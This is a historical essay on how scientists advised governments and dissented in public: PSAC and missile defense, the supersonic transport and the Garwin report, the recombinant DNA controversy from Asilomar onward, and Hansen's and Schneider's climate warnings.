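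Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Advice and Dissent*, studied how this system worked and where it failed. Both were young physicists who wanted more scientists to take their concerns to the public, so they were hardly neutral. According to their appendix, *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, PSAC had eighteen members, who met in Washington two days a month and supervised panels of several hundred other scientists. The Pentagon and other agencies already gave presidents plenty of technical information, but those agencies usually wanted money for something. Most of PSAC's members had jobs elsewhere, so telling the president that a favorite project wouldn't work didn't endanger their careers.

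In return, they kept their advice confidential and did not campaign against the president's decisions. Apart from the laws on classified information, this was mostly custom. In *Presidential Advisors*, a 1972 interview in The Harvard Crimson, a former science adviser said that he had been the president's assistant and obviously couldn't oppose him. Part-time advisers had fewer obligations, he said, but people still thought it "bad taste" for them to join a public debate.

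### What private advice achieved

The nuclear test ban is the best evidence that scientists can influence policy from inside government. Eisenhower had heard about testing mainly from the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories, which wanted to continue. In the spring of 1958, the President's Science Advisory Committee told him that a halt would benefit the country. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring posts could detect all but the smallest explosions. Eisenhower suspended American tests in the autumn, and they did not resume until 1961.

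The advisers then had to tell Eisenhower that, according to data from recent underground tests, small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Eisenhower left office without a comprehensive ban, to his great regret. In 1963 Kennedy signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without sending inspectors. Public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis did at least as much as PSAC to bring about the treaty. But the advisers had made it respectable inside the government to say that the United States could safely stop testing, which the atomic scientists had never managed to do from outside.

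PSAC also helped persuade Eisenhower and then Kennedy not to deploy a defense against ballistic missiles. Its influence faded under President Lyndon Johnson. In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara arranged for Johnson to hear from the men who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research. All but the current research director, John Foster, advised against deployment. Johnson was also hearing from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful senators, and Richard Nixon was preparing to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. That September Johnson approved a system called Sentinel, which the administration described as protection against a small Chinese attack.

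In the summer of 1966, members of Jason, a group of academic scientists who consulted for the Pentagon, wrote a secret report on the bombing of North Vietnam. They called the bombing ineffective and left out any moral objection. The report impressed McNamara, but the bombing continued. The Pentagon also took up a related proposal for an electronic barrier across the border, which grew into a much larger system of remote-controlled warfare. "I was a dupe," one of the study's leaders told Primack and von Hippel for their chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma*. He resigned from all his advisory posts.

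### The case against missile defense

In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had advised the government on missile defense, took their case to the public in *Scientific American*. Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell, had led the theorists at Los Alamos during World War II. Garwin worked at IBM and had served on PSAC. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin later described the article as a public summary of work they had done in PSAC panels. The Pentagon cleared it, though Bethe recalled spending ten days on the telephone to get permission for the talk on which they partly based it.

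Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would destroy incoming warheads in space, hundreds of miles away. Sprint would catch any that got through, seconds before they landed. Garwin and Bethe argued that an attacker could defeat this combination in several ways:

- **Decoys.** In space there is no air to slow anything down, so a metal-coated balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar cannot easily tell them apart. The atmosphere strips out the light objects, but by then it is too late for Spartan. Sprint still has time, but each battery can protect only a small area, and an attacker can choose a city without one.
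- **Blackout.** A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere knocks electrons loose from the air, and these absorb and bend radar waves. An attacker could explode one warhead early to blind the radar and send others in behind it. The defender's own interceptors could have the same effect.
- **Cost.** The attacker can watch the defense go up and then respond with more warheads or better decoys, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The defense also has to work the first time, against an attack that nobody has been able to rehearse.

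The argument applied to China as well as the Soviet Union. China had no intercontinental missiles yet, so its engineers could design them to get past Sentinel. Bethe said in Time's *The ABM* that their deployment "will probably be determined by our ABM system".

In March 1969 Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that the components were well designed and that Sprint could sensibly protect American missile silos, Time reported. A silo is much easier to defend than a city, because it is hard to damage and some losses are tolerable. That same month Nixon, now president, replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment mainly to defend silos. Bethe's concession was honest, but it complicated the critics' argument, because they now had to explain why equipment designed to protect cities was a poor way to protect silos.

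The public cared less about decoys than about having nuclear weapons nearby. In *Stopping Sentinel*, Primack and von Hippel describe how local scientists tracked down the planned sites. At least seven of the first ten were very close to population centers. Scientists around Chicago warned that an interceptor's warhead might explode by accident, a danger most experts considered minor. This selective emphasis worked far better than the main argument. Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, which removed the residents' objection but did not address the technical one.

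On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted to save the program. The critics lost, but Congress had hardly ever challenged a major weapons program on technical grounds before. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two missile-defense sites. It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to the treaty, because the administration also wanted Safeguard to trade away in the negotiations.

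During the debate, officials repeatedly cited scientists whose advice they kept secret. The deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, said he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky told the Senate that they had talked for half an hour after meeting by chance at an airport, and that he thought Safeguard unwise. In 1970 Foster told senators that a committee of scientists had found that the equipment would do the job. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, publicly contradicted him. Goldberger called the system "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle. Unlike these three, most advisers kept quiet when officials misled the public, according to von Hippel and Primack (1972) in *Public Interest Science*.

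### The supersonic transport

The government had been paying to develop a supersonic airliner since 1963, largely because Britain and France were building the Concorde. By 1969 the American design weighed more than twice its original target. It would have made a sonic boom along its whole route, and nobody was sure airlines could make money with it. Nixon ordered two reviews. Garwin, who chaired the panel of outside experts, recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. In September 1969 Nixon decided to go ahead and kept Garwin's report secret.

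Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had privately opposed the plane too. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidize something with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later he told Congress that he shared the president's faith in American industry. When a congressman pressed him, he replied, "I am a soldier." He also assured Representative Henry Reuss that it would be wrong to think of Garwin's report as highly critical. DuBridge could misdescribe the report because the secrecy that was supposed to protect frank advice kept Reuss from reading it.

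DuBridge had, however, mentioned the report in public, and congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. As Primack and von Hippel recount in *The Supersonic Transport*, Garwin explained that whenever Boeing failed to meet its specifications, the Federal Aviation Administration wrote easier ones. He also said that the plane would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off at once. This was correct, since the plane's expected noise was 17 decibels above the limit for ordinary jets, or about fifty times the sound energy. Someone on the ground would have judged it roughly three times as loud, but newspapers would not have reported that comparison. Garwin then wrote to editors, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the plane.

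The House approved more money in May 1970 by only 176 votes to 172. In December the Senate voted against it, 52–41, and in March 1971 both chambers ended the program, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

Garwin was an important witness, but he joined a campaign that others had built. William Shurcliff, a physicist working from his home near Boston, had started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. It grew to about 4,000 members and provided most of the campaign's money. In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman considers the booms the key to the victory. Facts alone had little effect on Congress, which still approved the money by a wide margin after Reuss forced the release of the other, very unfavorable review in the autumn of 1969. Over the next year, the environmental movement became a national force and the budget tightened. Primack and von Hippel conclude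 that Congress dropped the plane mainly because it had better uses for the money. Expert testimony that the plane was a poor investment made that decision easier to defend.

Garwin's report played no part in the votes. Two environmentalists had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but a district court dismissed the case, ruling that the White House science office was part of the president's staff and not an agency. In April 1971 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in an opinion by Chief Judge Bazelon. It held that the office was an agency because it evaluated federal programs as well as advising the president, and that the report was one of its records. The judges did not order the report's release. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (ELR) summary of the ruling, *Soucie v. David* (1971), they sent the case back to decide whether one of the act's exemptions applied,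 and noted that the government had not expressly claimed executive privilege. The administration released the report in August, which ended the case, according to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). The program had ended five months earlier.

### Garwin's rule and the objection to it

Garwin told Congress his own opinions and supported them from public sources, without leaking the report. Von Hippel and Primack quote his explanation, "I feel like a lawyer who has many clients." He said he could advise both Congress and the president so long as he did not use what he learned from one in working for the other. He thought this mattered because so few people understood the programs. He also noted that he was not a full-time member of the administration, so the rule would not have covered DuBridge.

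The rule protects documents and private conversations, but the comparison with lawyers is weaker than it sounds, because a lawyer may not represent two opponents in the same dispute. By 1970 Congress and the president were close to being opponents over the plane. Everyone in the hearing room also knew that Garwin had chaired the secret review, so his testimony left little doubt about what he had told Nixon.

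A president therefore had reason to feel betrayed even though Garwin disclosed no secrets. Presidents who expect to hear their advisers' doubts repeated in Congress may choose advisers who have none, or stop asking for advice. The advisers who stay may soften what they write. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel grant that an adviser can reasonably fear being replaced by a "yes man". But they think advisers overrate their future influence, because they compare the difficulty of the current fight with rosy hopes for the next one. They also argue that citizens, who will bear the risks, need the facts to defend themselves, and that an official who can safely mislead the public has less reason to listen to advisers.

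These are good reasons for an adviser to speak, but doing so still harms whoever advises the next president. Garwin's panel was blunt in 1969, when it expected its report to stay secret. Nixon ignored the report, so the country got little benefit from it until Garwin testified. One solution is to publish the technical evidence and keep only the political advice private. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, came to a similar view after scientists harshly criticized a leaked report on a weedkiller. He said that he now had to lay his scientific evidence "on the table" before making a decision. His statement opens Primack and von Hippel's chapter *Toward an Open Advisory System*.

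### Why Nixon abolished the committee

In January 1973, two months after winning reelection by a landslide, Nixon disbanded PSAC and announced that he would abolish the White House science office. Guyford Stever, director of the National Science Foundation, inherited part of the work. In his memoir, *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) wrote that the advisers' public challenges over missile defense and the supersonic transport were "certainly" an immediate reason for Nixon's decision. In 1969 the Nixon White House had already dropped the chemist Franklin Long as its choice to run the foundation because he opposed missile defense.

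The dates fit less neatly, since Garwin testified in 1970 and PSAC survived for more than two years afterwards. Nixon also kept the Council on Environmental Quality after its chairman, Russell Train, publicly warned in May 1970 that supersonic planes might damage the upper atmosphere. That council was harder to remove, though, because Congress had created it by law.

The Vietnam War damaged relations between scientists and the White House more broadly. Many university scientists opposed the war, and Nixon's staff tended to see them as part of a hostile academic world. But the advisers' own criticism of the war had been mostly private, and the best-known example came during Johnson's presidency. The war probably made the advisers' dissent over weapons and airplanes look like disloyalty.

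Nixon was also shrinking the White House staff. The same plan abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had campaigned against him. The staff cuts explain the timing better than revenge does, but they don't explain why he considered independent scientific advice expendable. The public dissent mattered most to that judgment. PSAC had been losing influence since Johnson, and after 1970 few people in the White House wanted to save it.

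Stever became science adviser while continuing to run the foundation, and he worked outside the White House. Nixon said he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology, although PSAC had been set up to check the department's claims. Congress acquired its own experts. Its Office of Technology Assessment began work in late 1973, and a House committee had opened an inquiry that July into how the government organized science, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974). In 1976 Congress restored a science office to the White House, with Stever as its first director. A standing presidential committee of outside scientists did not return until 1990.

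## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1980

Five months after Nixon announced the end of PSAC, a group of molecular biologists decided to warn the public about their own experiments. They had plenty of influence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of their work and let panels of fellow scientists choose the projects, so the field largely governed itself. The biologists risked that independence by admitting that the work might be dangerous.

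Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism, perhaps a toad, and splices it into a carrier, either a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another). The carrier takes the gene into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that made splicing much easier, because the pieces it cuts have "sticky" ends that attach to any other piece cut the same way.

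Much of the worry arose because the bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in human intestines. A laboratory strain carrying a gene for a toxin, a gene for antibiotic resistance or a gene from a tumor virus might escape and pass it to the strains inside people. In some experiments, scientists cut up an animal's entire DNA and cloned the pieces before anyone knew what they did. But the usual strain, K-12, had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and many biologists believed it could no longer survive anywhere else. Few of them were qualified to judge. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, most had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual precautions for handling germs.

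### The call for a pause

The first objections came from colleagues. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation in such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg asked other scientists what they thought and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

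In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, describes what followed. In June 1973, Boyer told a private scientific meeting in New Hampshire that he could now join DNA from different sources. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. With half a day of the conference left, the participants talked for about half an hour, then voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and publish the letter. They wrote that the new molecules might advance medicine, but that some might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public.

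The academy asked Berg to form a committee. When the committee met in April 1974, one member, Norton Zinder, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July, Berg and ten others, including Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, published an appeal to scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. They also asked NIH to write safety rules, and proposed an international meeting.

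The signers admitted that nobody had evidence the experiments had harmed anyone, and they did not estimate the chance of an accident because they had no basis for doing so. Newspaper coverage was more alarming. Several news organizations discovered the story at nearly the same time and raced to publish, which gave the impression that "the cataclysm was at hand", according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. By then, anyone reading *Science* would have known about the worries for almost a year.

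The appeal had no legal force, but scientists seem to have obeyed it, some grudgingly. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, wished the Americans had put it "less pompously". Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments and arguing for stricter limits, but he changed his mind within three years.

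### What Asilomar left out

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Berg chose the guests. Sixteen reporters could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues described the purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". The program therefore left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The organizers also assumed that scientists would make the decision.

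Berg later explained that the meeting had too little time for these subjects, and that it was premature to discuss applications so speculative and remote. The epidemics the scientists did discuss were also speculative, but researchers wanted to start the experiments within weeks, and biologists knew how to make a laboratory safer, whereas they had no special knowledge of ethics. Weapons also seemed less urgent than they had a few years earlier, because the United States and the Soviet Union were making progress on a ban, as Peterson notes. At the close of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then his government had secretly begun a large biological weapons program that would use genetic engineering.

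The organizers had less excuse for leaving out the question of who should decide, because people at the conference raised it. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organization of left-wing scientists. The signers, several of whom worked in the same field, did not believe that molecular biologists could wisely regulate themselves, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The group later complained in *Gene Implantation* that nearly everyone invited was a research director. The students and technicians who would handle the bacteria had hardly anyone to speak for them.

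That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists much the same thing. They said the public was paying for the research and government would insist on a role. One of them described how courts might hold a laboratory liable for an accident, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

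They nearly failed. When one panel proposed detailed precautions, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had ever handled germs capable of causing an epidemic. They admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 appeal but now called for ending the pause without the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH and one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". Nobody could say so, which made it hard to oppose precautions. Brenner also promoted continuing the work with bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

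The organizers stayed up the last night writing a statement. The next day, as the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands. Cohen protested that he could not support the statement without seeing its wording. He, Watson and two or three others voted no, and everyone else accepted that most work could resume under safeguards matched to its risk. The following day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules.

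Asilomar now has a reputation as a model for other fields. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) present it to people working on AI policy as an example of cooperation among experts, and mention the argument that the participants' commitment to open discussion stimulated public interest. The participants did agree remarkably fast, but most of the open discussion came later, and they had not planned it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

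### Cambridge holds hearings

NIH issued its full guidelines in the summer of 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, which required little more than good hygiene, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. They also graded the bacteria by how thoroughly researchers had disabled them. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more of both kinds of protection it needed. The guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins. However, the rules bound only scientists who took NIH's money, so a drug company could ignore them.

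By then the argument had spread well beyond molecular biology. In *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976), the Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists had founded in 1945, compared transplanting genes with splitting the atom and found three schools of thought among scientists. Two of the critics, the Nobel laureate George Wald and the biologist Ruth Hubbard, taught at Harvard, which wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, became their ally.

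Vellucci held public hearings in June and July 1976. He talked about monsters and incurable diseases, and wanted scientists to guarantee that there was no risk. Brenner had asked much the same question at Asilomar. The honest answer, that scientists could not give such a guarantee, had been an argument for precautions among biologists, but it sounded like an argument for a ban in front of a city council.

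The council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, later extended to six, and appointed a review board of residents. The board included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, but no molecular biologists. It spent more than a hundred hours on the issue, questioned scientists from both sides, and in January 1977 reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards and a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law in February.

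After six months of study, the laypeople reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH, although the biologists had feared that frightened laypeople would stop their work. The laypeople also insisted that residents must agree before scientists expose them to a risk, an issue that participants at Asilomar had avoided.

Similar disputes broke out in other university towns and in state legislatures. In many of them, local politicians, environmental groups and dissenting scientists worked together. They agreed that outsiders should have a say in the research, but their reasons differed. Environmental groups saw the research as another industrial hazard, like toxic chemicals. Science for the People wanted workers and communities to control research, and some of the others thought it was wrong to alter living things.

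Some of these partners made it easy for biologists to dismiss the rest. Wald and Hubbard had been asking where to put a laboratory, but Jeremy Rifkin's activist group, the People's Business Commission, was accusing the people who would work there of planning a master race. In March 1977, its members disrupted a forum at the National Academy of Sciences, chanting "We shall not be cloned", according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. They held up a banner with a quotation from Hitler until a biologist tore it.

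### The biologists turn against legislation

In early 1977 nearly everyone in Washington expected Congress to pass a law on recombinant DNA research. Even strong supporters of the research could see a case for one, because somebody had to regulate the companies. Kennedy wanted an independent national commission. According to Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, other bills would have had the secretary of health, education and welfare write the rules with advice from a committee of seventeen, most of them from outside DNA research. One of these bills set fines of up to $10,000 a day. Many biologists disliked the idea of a federal law but worried even more about facing different rules in every town.

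Opinion among them then changed quickly. In April, Curtiss wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into K-12 posed no danger to people, barring extreme carelessness. He had spent much of the time since Asilomar building a disabled version of the strain, and had learned how poorly even the ordinary one survived in the gut. His letter was influential because he had wanted stricter rules than Berg did in 1974. He wrote again in June about how the bills in Congress defined recombinant DNA (Curtiss 1977). Charles Yanofsky, a geneticist at Stanford, told Fredrickson that most of the lower-risk work needed no restrictions, and compared the guidelines to book burning.

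Others argued from evolution. *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in The Harvard Crimson that February, argued that a successful organism needs a reasonably balanced set of genes, so random combinations from distant species are likely to be unfit. That makes a superbug less likely, but it does not rule out a weak bacterium that makes its host ill before dying.

In June, 137 participants at that year's session of the New Hampshire conference where the public warnings had started signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. The same month, about fifty scientists, many of them experts on infectious disease, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They reviewed studies in which volunteers had swallowed the strain, and others in which researchers had tried and failed to make it cause disease by giving it genes from harmful bacteria. The chairman, Sherwood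 Gorbach, summed up the meeting in a letter to Fredrickson, reporting unanimous agreement that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ.

Opponents of the bills used Gorbach's letter effectively in Congress. They also circulated an unpublished experiment in which Cohen and a colleague found that living bacteria could join pieces of foreign DNA much as researchers did in a test tube. They argued that if nature already made such combinations, there was little reason to regulate people for making them. But Cohen's bacteria had done this under laboratory conditions that favored it, and nobody knew how often it happened elsewhere.

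The U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* covers twelve days of hearings between March and September. By the end of September, Kennedy had stopped supporting his own bill. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over several years, and none became law.

The biologists had other reasons to oppose regulation besides the evidence. That autumn, Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that General Electric already held three patents in genetic engineering and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for theirs. On August 1 the University of Minnesota's patent office wrote to a government patent lawyer to ask which bill deserved its efforts (Fornell, 1977). The scientists also cared, probably more, about being able to do their experiments. These interests explain why they lobbied so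 hard, but we can't infer from them whether the scientists were wrong about K-12.

### The dispute over the evidence

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that politics did more than new facts to end the controversy. Much uncertainty remained, she writes, and the biologists managed to narrow the question. People had at first worried about several dangers, including illness among laboratory workers, but by 1977 the question that mattered in Washington was whether K-12 could start an epidemic.

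Falmouth is her best example. The participants agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, but not that it was unlikely to pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, the danger the signers had emphasized in 1974. Two participants, Jonathan King of MIT and Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School, wrote to complain that Gorbach's summary gave the wrong impression. Legislators couldn't easily check the summary, because the proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, appeared only in May 1978.

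Some of the biologists who had called for the pause were even less careful. In one draft of a joint statement against legislation, they admitted that they needed more experiments to learn how a wider variety of altered organisms would survive. In another draft, they left this out and called their earlier fears exaggerated and unwarranted.

Wright also found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at NIH about how to test the risks. The plan was to put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and see whether they could infect animals. Meadows (2000), an environmental scientist who described Wright's discovery in a newspaper column, quotes one participant as saying that using bacteria known to cause disease would be wrong politically "even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and the group chose a weakened strain.

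This is damaging, since the participants themselves admitted avoiding the harder test. But the choice had a scientific defense, because most laboratories would be using weakened K-12. Meadows goes too far in concluding that the scientists were willing to lie. She writes that the disturbing results, in which some animals developed tumors, never appeared in a major scientific journal, but the researchers published their hamster tests in *Science* in 1979. Her complaint about the publicity is stronger. NIH presented the experiment as reassuring, and it largely was, because live bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not infect mice. But some of the viral DNA could still cause infection when researchers injected it in other forms, and two biologists, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* that December that this deserved more attention.

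Later results were not all favorable either. In December 1979 Goldstein, by then a member of NIH's advisory committee, reminded Fredrickson that some disabled strains had survived in human volunteers better than expected. Curtiss, who had built the strains, had already told Fredrickson this. Reporting it was to his credit and makes it harder to believe that he changed his mind in 1977 merely to escape regulation. A majority of the committee wanted to exempt K-12 work from the guidelines entirely. Fredrickson refused, but he let most of it proceed in P1 laboratories without national registration.

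Defenders reply that the scientists changed their minds as they learned more. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, makes this case in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He writes that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risks, so caution was sensible even though the research turned out to pose no unique dangers. He estimates that this caution delayed the research by two or three years at most, and he thinks that by raising the alarm before anyone was hurt, the scientists gave the public reason to trust them later.

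Experience has supported this view. Companies have used altered *E. coli* to make medicines since human insulin went on sale in 1982, and no epidemic has followed. But this does not show that the scientists described the evidence fairly in 1977. Much of the evidence was not new. Anderson and another British scientist had presented data at Asilomar indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass on its plasmids, but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb it. The scientists examined such evidence much more closely once Congress threatened to regulate them. They were right about K-12, and probably sincere, but they let legislators believe that experts had settled more than they had.

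They also found precautions easier to start than to stop. The 1976 guidelines had no clear revision procedure, so every proposal to relax a rule looked like a broken promise. NIH did not loosen them substantially until the end of 1978. By early 1979 Singer was complaining that the committee she had helped create was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency. A year or two later, some of Asilomar's organizers wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee, partly to reassure the public.

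Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg would not answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. He died in 2023. In February 2025, scientists met again at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, and this time the organizers put biological weapons on the program.

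## Climate scientists and the cap-and-trade coalition, 1988–2010

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 wanted their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and within three years they had better evidence about the danger. Climate scientists had a harder case to make, because the danger came from burning coal, oil and gas, which nearly everyone did, and its worst effects were decades away. By the time the evidence was beyond dispute, it would be too late to prevent much of the harm. From 1988 on, these scientists disagreed about how strongly to warn the public. The environmental groups that took the issue to Congress had to decide what to ask for and how much to talk about the climate.

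### Hansen's 99 percent

On June 23, 1988, during a severe drought, James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the Earth was warming and that people were changing its climate. He was describing the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide and some other gases trap heat near the Earth's surface.

In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) said he had "99 percent confidence" that the recent warming trend was real. Recent temperatures were about 0.4°C above the 1950–1980 average, and he said natural variation would produce that much warming by chance only about 1% of the time. People remember him applying the 99% figure to a broader claim.

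A real warming trend could still have some other cause, such as a brighter sun, and Hansen claimed only "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was responsible. The warming was about as large as his computer models predicted, and some details also fit, such as the upper atmosphere cooling while the ground warmed. But he described this pattern as "at best just beginning to emerge". He then summed up more boldly, saying that "the greenhouse effect has been detected, and it is changing our climate now."

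These statements were easy to confuse. The Press Herald (1988) reported that Hansen saw only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Sympathetic climate scientists made the same mistake thirty years later, when a post on their blog RealClimate, *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), applied the 99% to the human cause too.

A worse misunderstanding concerned the drought. Hansen told the senators that the greenhouse effect changed the odds of drought, but that they could not blame any particular drought on it. By his model's estimate, the chance of a hot summer in Washington would rise from 33% to somewhere between 55% and 70% by the 1990s. But people watching crops die on the evening news thought he had blamed the drought on global warming. The climatologist Stephen Schneider said in his 1989 congressional testimony and in *Global Warming* that many scientists who had not read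 Hansen's statement thought so too, and were angry about it. When researchers traced the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, newspapers announced that the greenhouse effect hadn't caused it after all, refuting a claim Hansen had never made.

Despite the confusion, the testimony got attention. Surveys in the following months found that 68% of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981, and members of Congress had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of the year, according to Grist's *A Climate Hero*. The heat and drought surely contributed, and the surveys were seven years apart, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Hansen. He kept his job, but in 1989 the White House budget office rewrote his testimony for another hearing to make his conclusions sound less certain. Hansen tipped off Senator Al Gore, and the story embarrassed the administration.

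Hansen was right about the cause, and he said so before most of his colleagues were willing to. In 1989 Schneider still thought scientists would need another decade or two to be sure they had detected the greenhouse effect in the temperature record. Hansen's forecasts were somewhat too warm. His model warmed by 4.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled, and RealClimate estimates that about 3.6°C would have matched later temperatures better.

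### Schneider on being effective and being honest

Schneider gave the best-known statement of the problem in an interview with *Discover* magazine in October 1989. He said that he and his colleagues had promised as scientists to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of a disaster. That required public support, and to get it they had to get on the news, "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and make "little mention of any doubts". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".

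Schneider's next sentence was "I hope that means being both." Critics who quoted the interview as a confession usually left it out. In a 1996 article for the newsletter of the American Physical Society, the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", but those words appear nowhere in the interview. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to press. Schneider (1996) replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about sound bites, which leave no time for either the caveats or the full range of threats.

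Leaving out the sentence does change the meaning, because Schneider then seems to recommend trading honesty for influence. But the full quotation is still troubling, because he says scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and hoping to be both honest and effective doesn't help someone with ten seconds on television.

Schneider's practical advice was better. He recommended metaphors that express both urgency and uncertainty. Hansen's talk of changed odds does this, and it takes no longer to say than a flat prediction. Schneider also recommended writing articles and books at several levels of detail, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. This protects scientists from the charge of hiding something, but few television viewers will look for the book. He wanted scientists to separate what can happen and how likely it is, which are scientific questions, from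 what to do about it, which depends on values. He also wanted them to explain whether the probabilities they gave came from data or from their own judgment.

He had followed this advice in Congress that May. He told the House subcommittee that a warming of several degrees Celsius within fifty years was "a better-than-even bet" and that he favored acting now as insurance. He called the second statement his own value judgment, which other citizens were free to reject. He was candid about what he believed and how much of it was opinion, though the bet looks bad today, since the world has warmed by roughly one degree since 1989.

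### Scientific reticence

By the 2000s Hansen thought his colleagues were making the opposite mistake, keeping their fears to themselves. During a lawsuit over California's limits on car emissions, he testified that the sea would probably rise by more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer for the car industry asked him to name one expert on ice sheets who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although several had told him in private how worried they were. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, argued that scientists' delay in speaking out could be dangerous.

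Hansen had seen the same thing after his 1988 testimony. At a conference in Massachusetts the next year, scientists told a reporter from *Science* that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably under way. One complained that Hansen was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is close to preference falsification, though some may have wanted stronger evidence for a public statement than for a secret vote.

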